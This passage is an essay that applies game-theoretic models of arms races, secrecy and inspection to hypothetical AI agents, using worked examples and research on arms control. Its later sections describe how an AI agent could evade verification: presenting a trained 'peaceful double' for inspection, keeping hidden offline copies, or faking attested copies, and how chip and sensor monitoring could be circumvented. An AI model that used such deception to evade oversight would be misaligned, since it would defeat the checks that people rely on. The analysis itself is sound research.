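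If he can't see them, neither agent can be predictable. If Ben were sure that Ada had armed, he would offer 55, and she could save the 12 units and collect the 55 unarmed. If he were sure that she hadn't, he would offer 35, and she would gain 20 by spending 12. The only stable outcome is for both to leave their choice partly to chance:

- Ada arms with probability 0.4. At that level, both of Ben's offers are worth 45 to him, so he is willing to make either.
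- Ben offers 55 with probability 0.4. An unarmed Ada then expects 35 + 0.4 × 20 = 43, the same as an armed one.

They fight when Ada has armed and Ben makes the low offer, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| | Ben can see her weapons | Ben can't see her weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ada arms | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a fight | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average spending on arms | 12 | 4.8 |
| Average loss from fighting | 0 | 7.2 |
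| Ada's average payoff | 43 | 43 |
| Ben's average payoff | 45 | 45 |

Secrecy more than halves arming but causes fights, and the total waste is 12 units whether Ada arms openly or in secret. Neither agent has a reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. But neighbours who would suffer from a fight should want Ada's weapons visible, while those who fear the weapons themselves should want them hidden.

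The waste stays equal if weapons have a different price. If arming takes *k* units, for any *k* below 20, a secretive Ada still arms with probability 0.4. She spends 0.4*k* on average and the two lose 0.6*k* in fights, for a total of *k*. When weapons are more expensive, Ada arms just as often, but Ben makes the low offer more often, because an unarmed Ada must end up no better off than one who has paid for weapons. If arming took 18 units, he would make the low offer nine times out of ten, and they would fight 36 per cent of the time.

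Ada created private information in this example by choosing unpredictably, since neither agent had any at the start. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, credit this line of argument to Meirowitz and Sartori. If some level of arms guaranteed peace and nobody could observe it, a country could skip the spending and still have peace. Its rivals would realise this, so the guarantee would collapse. Fearon's account of war starts with leaders who know things that their rivals don't. Meirowitz and Sartori's argument explains why rational leaders would end up in that position even if they started out knowing the same things.

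Secret weapons may also work better than visible ones, as in Lindsey's model. Suppose that surprise raises an armed Ada's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. A fight is then worth 65 to her, so Ben has to offer 65 to be safe. By the same reasoning as before, Ada arms with probability 0.5, Ben makes the safe offer with probability 0.6, and they fight a fifth of the time. Ada averages 53 units instead of the 43 she would get by arming openly, so she is no longer indifferent and prefers to keep her choice secret.

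### When Ada can set the terms

The waste is equal in the first example only because Ben makes the only offer. If Ada instead makes one final demand and Ben can see that she has armed, he will concede up to 85, so she arms and keeps 73 rather than the 65 she would keep unarmed.

If Ben can't see Ada's weapons, she never arms. An unarmed Ada could make the same demand as an armed one, so Ben has no reason to concede more than 65. Weapons would still help her if he refused and they fought, but she would end up with 43 units after subtracting the units spent on weapons. She does better to stay unarmed and demand 65, which wastes nothing and leaves Ben with 35 instead of 15.

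Ada now always arms if Ben can inspect her and never arms if he can't, so inspection wastes 12 units. It leaves Ada 8 units better off and Ben 20 units worse off. Ben would therefore refuse to look, provided that Ada knew this before she decided whether to arm.

On average, tossing a coin to decide who makes the final offer gives the even split used earlier. If Ben expects Ada to be unarmed, secret weapons gain her 20 units when he makes the offer and nothing when she does. The average gain is 10 units, less than the 12 the weapons use up, so not arming is stable. There is also a stable outcome in which she arms 40 per cent of the time, so secrecy allows restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

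Now suppose both agents can arm, and they split the 100 units evenly based on whatever strength each can see. Either may refuse the split and fight. If weapons are visible, both arm and each ends up with 38, as before.

If weapons are hidden, the split is always 50–50, and arming helps only an agent that then refuses the split. Refusing gives it 55 units against an unarmed opponent, 5 more than the split. Weapons that take 12 units aren't worth that gain, so nobody arms and each agent gets 50. If weapons took only 3 units, each agent would arm about 36 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and an armed agent would sometimes refuse the split in the hope that its opponent was unarmed.

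| Units used up by arming | Visible: chance that each arms | Visible: each gets | Hidden: chance that each arms | Hidden: chance of a fight | Hidden: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 44.75 |

Visibility increases arming in both rows, but it leaves the agents worse off in the first and better off in the second. When weapons are cheap, the agents lose more from fights than from the extra arming that visibility encourages.

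Jackson and Morelli found a similar cost in a model where countries observe each other's weapons before choosing between war and peace. Raising the chance that the countries could negotiate a binding settlement made peace more likely, but it could leave them worse off overall, because they armed more to improve their bargaining positions or to offset a rival's. It also made armament levels more varied and potential disputes more common. Jackson and Morelli report the same changes in data on wars and armaments from 1816 to 2000, but this is weak support for the mechanism, since much else changed over that period.

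### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) studies a big power that may attack a small one. The small power has no advanced weapons but can pay for a programme that might produce them. It can then admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. It doesn't know whether the big power's leader is a dove, who doesn't want to attack; a hawk, who attacks even an armed opponent; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

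In a simplified version, Ada is the small power. Ben is a dove with probability 0.5, an opportunist with probability 0.4 and a hawk with probability 0.1. If Ben attacks, Ada loses 50 units if she is unarmed and 10 if she is armed. She loses 6 units by running a weapons programme, which works half the time. If Ben is an opportunist, he gains 10 by attacking Ada when she is unarmed and loses 20 by attacking her when she is armed.

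If inspectors always report what Ada has, opportunists and hawks both attack when she is unarmed. Without a programme she therefore loses 25 units on average. With one, she loses 19:

- She pays 6 for the programme.
- Half the time it works and only a hawk attacks, so her average loss is 1.
- Half the time it fails and her average loss is 25, as before.

She therefore always starts the programme.

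Without inspections, the programme saves Ada 20 units on average whenever Ben attacks, so it is worth 6 units only if the chance of an attack is at least 0.3. That chance would be 0.5 if she never started the programme, because opportunists would attack, and 0.1 if she always started it, because they would hold off. In equilibrium, Ada starts the programme two-thirds of the time and opportunists attack half the time, which makes the chance of an attack 0.3. Her average loss is 15 instead of 19.

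Baliga and Sjöström describe this doubt as a substitute for weapons, because it protects Ada even when she has none. They trace the effect of inspections to a commitment problem. Ben can't commit to not attacking if inspectors find Ada unarmed, so she arms to avoid having to report that she is weak. If Ben could make that commitment, inspections would no longer have this effect.

An armed Ada would normally want to show her weapons to scare off opportunists, and unraveling would then expose an unarmed Ada. In the model this needn't happen, because a few small powers have a "crazy" leader, who might pass the weapons to terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't tell what kind of leader owns them. If revealing weapons convinced Ben that Ada was such a leader, opportunists would attack her too. In the example, the chance of an attack would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, so she does better to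 keep her weapons secret. (The calculations above leave out crazy leaders because they are rare.) The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power reveals everything and another in which it reveals nothing, so the theory doesn't determine which will occur.

Only some types of leader in the big power benefit from doubt about the small power's weapons. Doves and hawks have already decided what to do, so they learn nothing useful from inspections and prefer the arrangement with fewer weapons. Opportunists want to know whom they can safely attack. In the example, an opportunistic Ben gains 5 units on average with inspections and nothing without them. In some versions of the model, the leader can send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. Opportunists send a tough message demanding inspections, which leads the small power to arm, while doves and hawks both send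 a conciliatory one. This works only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves, since otherwise the small power would arm even after a conciliatory message.

Doubt reduces arming only when weapons are moderately expensive. Ada would start a programme that cost less than 2 units whether or not Ben could see the result, and she wouldn't start one that cost more than 12 units even under inspection. Baliga and Sjöström agree with the conventional case for inspections when weapons are expensive enough, because a small power then stays unarmed even if it can't hide anything.

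Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Iraq, which had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about it, apparently because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström also cite a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that ambiguity protected his country from sanctions.

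### When nobody wants to attack an unarmed opponent

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compared the same two arrangements and viewed inspections more favourably. They noted that only four countries remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while 190 had accepted its inspections. If doubt about whether a country had weapons were such a good substitute for having them, more countries should have stayed out.

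In the model, a government either wants nuclear weapons for their own sake or would want them only if it expected an attack. A stronger rival doesn't know which kind it faces. The rival can attack, do nothing, or pay the government to verifiably give up its weapons.

Without inspections, Ada and Ben can end up fighting even if Ada has no wish for weapons. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that she wants weapons for their own sake, and he would lose 40 units if she did and acquired them. His expected loss from leaving her alone is 20. If he would lose 15 by attacking her once she is armed, and more than that by buying her off, he attacks. Ada, who otherwise wouldn't want weapons, buys them because she expects the attack, and Ben attacks because he can't tell that her reasons are defensive. If he could see that she had no weapons, he would gain nothing by attacking, and she would have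 no need to arm.

Benson and Wen found that doubt is better for both sides only under limited conditions, and that in most cases inspections are more likely to lead to peace without weapons. A rival is also more willing to make concessions when it can verify what it gets in return. They suggest this may help explain why governments accept inspections.

The two models disagree mainly because the stronger side wants different things in each. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist would like to attack an opponent it knows to be unarmed. Benson and Wen's rival worries only about weapons, so it would only lose by attacking an unarmed government. Proof that she is unarmed therefore endangers Ada in the first model and protects her in the second. Between AI agents, the effect of such proof would depend on whether one agent could profit by seizing what the other has or only wanted to be safe from it.

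### Stopping a visible build-up

So far, Ben could respond only after Ada had her weapons. If arming takes time, he can also attack while she is still building them. Debs and Monteiro (2013) conclude in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when arming is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters large, rapid shifts in power.

Whether Ben would carry out this threat depends on how much the weapons would improve Ada's odds. If he attacks before they are ready, he fights at even odds and expects 35. If he waits, he has to offer an armed Ada as much as a fight would be worth to her.

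- If the weapons would raise her chance of winning to 0.7, he would offer 55 and keep 45. That is more than 35, so he tolerates the build-up.
- If they would raise it to 0.9, he would have to offer 75 and would keep only 25. He attacks.

The turning point is a chance of 0.8, where the shift is worth 30 units, the same amount the two would lose in a fight.

Ada can predict this. If she openly built the stronger weapons, Ben would attack, leaving her with 35 − 12 = 23, so she stays unarmed and gets 35. She would build the weaker ones, because that gets her 43. Visibility therefore prevents only the more dangerous build-up.

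Now suppose that Ben can see Ada's stronger weapons once she has finished them but may miss the build-up. He detects it with probability *s* and never raises a false alarm. If he neither detects nor attacks the build-up, Ada gains 40 units before paying for the weapons. She has no reason to try if (1 − *s*) × 40 is no more than 12, so Ben can deter her with imperfect monitoring as long as *s* is at least 0.7.

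When monitoring is worse than that, neither agent can be predictable. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's proofs give these results for Ada and Ben:

| Chance that Ben detects a build-up | Chance that Ada arms | Chance that Ben attacks after detecting nothing | Overall chance of a fight | Share of attacks made when Ada was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 16% |
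| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 5% |
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Better monitoring makes fights slightly less likely and mistaken attacks much rarer. But until it is good enough to deter Ada completely, it also makes her more likely to arm. As monitoring improves, Ben is more reassured when he detects nothing, so he attacks less often without evidence. A build-up that escapes notice is then more likely to succeed.

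Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, reached a similar conclusion. In their model, one state imperfectly observes another's nuclear programme over time and waits until the weapons seem imminent before attacking. They found that policies meant to reduce proliferation, including better monitoring, may instead encourage it. Better monitoring doesn't guarantee less arming in their model or in Ada's case, but the reasons may differ because their model has many stages and allows bargaining over a deal.

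Debs and Monteiro also extended their model to many rounds, in which a preventive war stops the other side from arming only for a limited time. In their formulas, the longer that time is, the less often the weaker side arms. The stronger side still attacks without evidence just as often, so more of those attacks hit a state that isn't arming.

In the longer game, the stronger side could also reward its rival for staying unarmed. But having to pay every round makes a war that ends the payments more attractive. A peaceful arrangement is possible only if the payments needed to discourage arming are small enough compared with the cost of a war, spread over the time the war would keep the rival weak. Debs and Monteiro show that this condition can fail even when both sides care a great deal about the future.

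They illustrate their theory with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Baliga and Sjöström also used Iraq, to show how doubt can replace weapons. Saddam may have relied on doubt about his weapons because he thought it would deter an attack, and the same doubt may have led the United States to attack a country that wasn't building them. Doubt can therefore reduce arming and still cause a war. A single case chosen as an illustration can't show how often either happens.

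All of this depends on Ben having time to act. If Ada could arm before he could respond, he would gain nothing by watching her build, and visible weapons would earn her a better deal, as in the first example. Software agents might be able to arm much faster than states can.

### When weapons accumulate

The arms in these examples are bought all at once. Fearon's working paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) instead models states that can build one unit of arms in each period, keep what they have built, and attack at any time. A state wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as its opponent. Each state sees what the other has built in a period only after both have made their choices for that period.

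If *m*, the advantage an attacker needs, is 1.5, neither side is safe with one unit each, since an opponent that built one more would have twice as many. Two units each aren't enough either, because one more would give an opponent exactly the 1.5-to-one advantage it needs. With three each, a sudden extra unit gives an advantage of only four to three, so an attack would fail. Both sides therefore build three units and stop. In general, they stop at the first whole number above 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, each side builds only one unit. As *m* approaches 1, the number each side builds grows without limit.

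A period in this model is the time one side has to build before the other can notice and respond, so worse monitoring makes it longer. If each side could build two units unnoticed, and always built in pairs, they would stop at six units each instead of three. Fearon concludes that states need more arms for a stable peace when they are worse at detecting a sudden build-up. Better monitoring therefore reduces arming, but each side still arms to deter an attack.

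Reaching a stable level of arms can also take so many resources that the states prefer to fight at the start. Fearon shows that this is more likely when attackers have a greater advantage, because stability then requires more weapons. Poor monitoring also increases the number of weapons needed for stability.

If one state wants territory and the other wants only security, each has to keep the other uncertain about whether it will arm. War is possible if the aggressive state arms and the defensive one doesn't. But in all five of Fearon's numerical examples, only the defensive state armed more than 97 per cent of the time, and the chance of war never exceeded about 1.6 per cent.

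Jackson and Morelli's model shows that two countries may go to war even if they can see each other's finished weapons. The countries arm at the same time, observe each other's weapons, and then decide whether to attack. If war is moderately costly, it is certain to happen eventually. If both countries armed equally and never fought, one could save money by arming slightly less without making an attack worthwhile for the other. That arrangement therefore can't last, and the countries vary their arms unpredictably. At low levels a country attracts attacks, at high levels it may launch them, and at levels in between it only deters them.

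Jackson and Morelli contrast this with an older model by Powell in which countries take turns. Each country knows that the other can see its arms and respond before the first can change them, and the result is lasting peace. Both models let countries see each other's arms, so the difference is timing. Seeing a decision to arm in time to respond would help Ada and Ben more than inspecting arsenals they had already chosen.

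### Conditions that decide the direction

These results don't support a general claim that visibility increases or reduces arming. The table compares visible weapons with hidden ones under different conditions.

| Condition | Effect of visibility on arming | Effect on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ben makes the only offer and would tolerate the shift in strength | More (from 0.4 to 1 in the example) | Less (from 0.24 to 0) |
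| A deal rewards visible strength, and weapons are too expensive to buy just for a surprise fight | More | None in either case |
| A deal rewards visible strength, and weapons are cheap | More | Less |
| The stronger side would attack an opponent it knew to be unarmed (Baliga and Sjöström) | More, if weapons have a middling price | Could go either way |
| The stronger side fears only the other's weapons (Benson and Wen) | Less in most cases | Less in most cases |
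| The shift in strength would be large, and the other side can attack in time (Debs and Monteiro) | Less if monitoring is reliable, but partial improvements can mean more | Less |
| Both sides build up over time and fear a sudden increase (Fearon) | Less | Less, if it makes a stable level of arms cheaper to reach |

Visibility reduces fighting more consistently than it reduces arming. It prevents fights by correcting mistakes about each side's strength, whatever the terms of the deal. But it makes weapons more useful for getting a better deal and less useful for gaining a sudden advantage, so its effect on arming depends on what the agents want weapons for.

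How much an agent gains from arming also depends on the rule for dividing the prize. Suppose Ben's code followed the earlier rule, which offers Ada half the prize or what a fight is worth to her, whichever is more. She would then have no reason to arm for 12 units, and visibility would no longer increase arming.

The works behind this table rely on mathematical models and historical cases, and neither shows how real agents would behave if only visibility changed. An experiment could test this by letting one agent pay to arm before bargaining and showing the purchase to the other agent in half of the games. If the first example is right, visibility would raise arming from 40 to 100 per cent of games and cut fights from 24 per cent to none. Researchers could adapt the bargaining experiments that Erdogan and colleagues ran on language models, which already vary what each side knows. They would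 need to add a weapon, a price for it and the option to fight.

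## Agreements not to arm and the limits of inspection

If Ada and Ben both arm, their weapons cancel out and each has spent 12 units for nothing. Both would be better off if neither armed, so two agents that can inspect each other might agree not to arm. For the agreement to last, each must have a reason to keep it and a way to check that the other is keeping it.

### Why both arm

Suppose both can arm, each can see the other's weapons, and they split the surplus evenly. These are their payoffs after the cost of arming, with Ada's first:

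| | Ben stays unarmed | Ben arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada stays unarmed** | 50, 50 | 30, 58 |
| **Ada arms** | 58, 30 | 38, 38 |

Ada gains 8 units by arming whether or not Ben arms, and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore arm and get 38 units each, although they would get 50 each if neither armed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with arming as defection.

Programs that read each other can escape this dilemma, as they did in the original game. Suppose each agent submits a program that stays unarmed if it can establish that the other program will too, and arms otherwise. If Ada switched to a program that arms, Ben's would also arm, and she would get 38 instead of 50. Mutual restraint is therefore a program equilibrium, but so is a pair of programs that always arm.

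The programs must be in place before either agent arms. If Ada has already spent her 12 units on weapons, Ben's program detects this and arms too, and each ends up with 38. Ada could still agree to scrap her weapons, but a 50–50 split would then leave her with 38 after her spending, no more than if she kept them, so Ben would have to offer her more. If she got 56 of the 100 units, each would end up with 44.

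A program also restrains only what it controls. If Ada owns a workshop that her program doesn't run, Ben could understand the program perfectly and still face an armed opponent, so he needs to inspect more than her code.

### What inspectors must find, and what they must not

Suppose Ada and Ben promise not to arm and let inspectors in. If the inspectors find weapons, Ben has time to arm as well, and Ada gets 38. If the inspectors miss the weapons, she reveals them when bargaining begins and gets 58. If the probability of discovery is *s*, cheating gives her 58 − 20*s* on average, so she keeps her promise if *s* is at least 0.4. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter her. Inspection has to be more reliable when arming takes fewer resources. If arming took only 3 units, the inspectors would have to catch her at least 85 per cent of the time.

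Governments can usually reach this standard by opening enough of their territory, yet they rarely agree to limit arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could have saved some of this by negotiating the same outcome without the weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because inspection could remove it. Their explanation is that inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

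This trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose Ada and Ben have agreed on a 50–50 split, and what Ben's inspectors learn would help him only if he attacked Ada while she was unarmed. Each 10-point increase in the chance of detection raises his chance of winning such an attack by 2 percentage points if the trade-off is mild, or 5 if it is severe.

| Chance of catching Ada | Value of cheating to Ada | Value of attacking to Ben (mild trade-off) | Value of attacking to Ben (severe trade-off) |
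|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54 | 39 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 43 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 47 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 51 | 75 |

The agreement holds only if neither cheating nor attacking is worth more than 50. With a mild trade-off, any detection rate from 0.4 to 0.75 works. With a severe one, Ada cheats if the rate is below 0.4 and Ben attacks if it is above 0.3, so no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum rate the transparency requirement and the maximum rate the security requirement.

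Their own model runs over many rounds. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a split or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to pay for work on weapons. Everyone finds out if the work succeeds. Before then, the monitoring state may detect the work, more often if it has inspectors there, and it never raises a false alarm. Without a deal, the other state keeps inspectors out and works on weapons, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or fights.

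A deal that relies only on the monitoring state's own intelligence is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round's work produces weapons, *k* is the cost of that work, τ is the chance of detecting work that hasn't yet succeeded, and δ is the value of the next round relative to this one. *W* is what the arming state expects from a conflict once it has weapons, *V* is what it expects if the deal collapses, and *S* is the total that the deal saves the two states. The left side is the reward the cheating state would lose if discovered, multiplied by the chance that it is discovered. The right side is the gain from cheating for one round.

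Suppose Ada and Ben divide 100 units in every round, value each round at nine tenths of the one before, and treat victory as permanent. If Ada works on arming for a round, she uses 12 units and has a 0.1 chance of raising her probability of winning a fight from 0.5 to 0.7. Without a deal, Ben would rather fight at once than let her keep trying, and the fight would destroy 30 units. The condition becomes 2.7 + 24.3τ ≥ 6, where τ is the probability that Ben detects her work, so a deal is possible if τ is at least about 14 per cent.

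If Ben needs inspectors to detect that much, a deal in the model must also give Ada at least what she could expect from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which is about 492 units in present value. That leaves Ben at most 508 of the 1,000 units at stake, so he would attack if inspections raised his chance of winning above about 52 per cent. When victory is permanent, inspections that leak even a little useful military information can therefore prevent a deal.

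If inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could look harder and would never need to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both states can arm and inspect. In that case, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to rule out a deal that depends on inspectors.

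The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and what lies near it. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to enter many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

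Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations. In one, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. American intelligence could not provide it, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Convincing proof would have required access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons.

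This differs from Baliga and Sjöström's explanation, in which Saddam kept his enemies guessing to deter an attack. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he was protecting his regime from the inspectors and that the evidence contradicts the idea that he wanted to deter Iran. If Saddam relied on doubt about his weapons to deter an attack, any convincing proof that he had disarmed would have endangered him, but if he feared what inspectors would learn about his security, a way of checking for weapons without exposing his security arrangements might have prevented the war.

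Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly to military production, and conscription could expand an army just as quickly. Intrusive Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that inspection could check such forces, and France insisted on inspections. But Britain's naval leadership warned that some British stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level" and that inspectors would expose the shortages. British ministers also feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

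In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors on each other's territory to verify the freeze. The talks failed. By 1972, American satellites could reliably detect missile silos but not the missiles inside them. The SALT I agreement, signed that year, therefore limited launchers instead of missiles and needed no inspectors.

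The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed on-site inspections because it banned missiles that were carried on vehicles and could evade satellites. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory, and the CIA recommended giving up on inspection altogether. The treaty used narrower inspections, including continuous monitoring of the exit from one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, an X-ray sensor measured the second stage of each missile that left. Inspectors could then distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, without opening the container. By the time of the treaty, Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken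 them.

The arms races in these three settings make up almost 40 per cent of all global arming over the past two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off between transparency and security explains a substantial part of the world's failure to control arms. But the figure covers all the rivals' spending, and the cases don't show how much of it safer inspections would have saved.

### Other reasons that agreements fail

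The paired Cold War cases don't isolate the effect of inspection. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in the appendix, the Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because it would have locked in an American lead. Satellites had improved by 1972, but the Soviet Union's relative position had changed too. A new Soviet leadership came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, so its new view of the risks of inspection may reflect a wider change in policy.

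Many historians blame domestic politics, especially hawks who distrusted any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government could satisfy its hawks with more intrusive inspections if those inspections carried no risk. They also looked for evidence that the interwar powers chose warships because they were offensive weapons. Negotiators argued about which weapons were offensive, but each government tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive, and they never agreed on a definition.

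A state may also want an arms race that it expects to win. Coe and Vaynman cite Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) for the point that the United States favoured limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Suppose arming takes 3 units for Ada and 25 for Ben. Ben won't arm, because weapons would improve his deal by only 20 units. Ada arms and ends up with 67, so she would refuse an agreement that left both unarmed with 50 each.

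Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer the cheapest way to get it. Ada and Ben would both be better off if she stayed unarmed and received 68 units than if she armed. But he would concede at most 70 and she would accept no less than 67, so they have only 3 units to gain and could easily fail to agree on how to share them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* uses Thomas Schelling's work to make a related argument. Each side weighs the benefits of cooperating against its wish for the best possible terms, so both must be open to a deal before it matters how they would enforce one.

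Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, is more pessimistic, arguing that Russia and China want to overturn the present order while the United States wants to preserve it, so they have no shared interest in stability. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's ambitions don't matter if inspectors would catch it arming in time, because arming would then gain it nothing. Trachtenberg's objection is stronger if a rival wants something that no deal acceptable to the other side could give it. An article in War on the Rocks points out that, outside the American–Russian relationship, states have made agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

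Good inspection also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among the treaties that states have abandoned. It adds that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the United States and Russia had extended that treaty for five years in 2021.

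### When the weapon is a file

AI agents could arm by acquiring more computing power, training for new skills or making more copies of themselves. Most of these also have peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and distinctive.

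AI agents would probably also face a severe trade-off between transparency and security. A country's secrets are spread over many places, so inspectors can visit one without seeing the rest, but much of what an AI agent knows and can do may lie in a single set of weights. Anyone who could search the weights for a dangerous skill might also find the agent's plans and weaknesses, or copy the agent. Conditional disclosure might help, because a sealed device could report only whether the agent had broken the agreement. The INF factory sensor did something similar for missiles.

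Such a device still has to examine the right agent. Clifton's proposal that agents let each other inspect copies of themselves depends on the copy being genuine. Ada could train a peaceful double for Ben to examine while she did her real work elsewhere. If Ben could read the memory of the machine he was talking to, he would learn what that machine runs, but not whether a different version was waiting offline for a signal. Similarly, a digital signature shows that whoever holds the key approved a file, not that the file is the only one in use. Secure hardware can attest to a program only on the machine that contains it. To be sure that the copy represents Ada, Ben would need to account for every machine that could run her.

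Ben doesn't have to be certain that the copy is genuine, either. As in the inspection example, Ada gets 58 if a fake copy lets her arm unnoticed and 50 if she is honest. A test that exposed fakes 40 per cent of the time, early enough for Ben to arm, would therefore deter her.

Clifton also mentions an alternative sometimes called a "value handshake", in which the agents build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Ada and Ben would no longer have to read each other's intentions. But Ben would still need to know that Ada hadn't kept a private copy of herself with access to weapons.

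A genuine copy may also reveal little. The code that runs a neural network is short and looks much the same for a peaceful agent as for an aggressive one, because the differences lie in billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they gave off. It argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen, and that research on the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to provide evidence all experts would accept. Ben could test Ada's copy instead, but as Duclaux and colleagues showed, such information changes nothing if Ada can always build an agent that looks the same and acts differently.

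### Measuring what an agent can do

If an agreement limited an agent's abilities instead of its intentions, Ben would have to measure those abilities. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this would be unusually hard. His subject is conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities, but several of his reasons also apply between AI agents. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score, such as 90 per cent of questions answered correctly, into a chance of winning a conflict. The fighting might be mostly digital, with few past cases to learn from. Systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones developers tested them in.

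Difficulty in predicting who would win need not by itself cause a fight, since two equally unsure agents could still arrive at the same estimate. Goldstein thinks that people and AI systems would often disagree, because they would analyse evidence differently, people would tend to be overconfident, and uncertainty would make bluffing more effective. Two agents built on similar models might disagree less, but if each were too optimistic about its own chances, there could still be no deal that both preferred to a fight.

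Even a limit that both sides could measure might be hard to negotiate. Goldstein points out that bargaining over an AI system's right to improve itself means bargaining over future power. Any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in strength, which gives the other side a reason to attack first. He recommends better monitoring of AI capabilities and a cap on how fast they increase.

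### Counting chips instead of reading minds

Arms agreements have often covered only what governments could see, such as ships and missile silos. Most research on verifying AI agreements takes the same approach and focuses on monitoring the computing power used to build and run large systems. This research concerns agreements between states, but AI agents would need the same evidence to know what machines a rival controlled.

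Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking what a state declares and finding what it doesn't. They consider projects that use thousands of specialised AI chips for several months, and propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep records of what they compute for confidential analysis | The other side may not trust the manufacturer |
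| Taps on the network | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
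| Interviews | Questioning staff exposes inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Hard for outsiders to check |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way. They found plausible answers to every circumvention tactic they identified, but expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they would work less well against an AI agent that could arm without human help, because nobody on its staff would know enough to report it.

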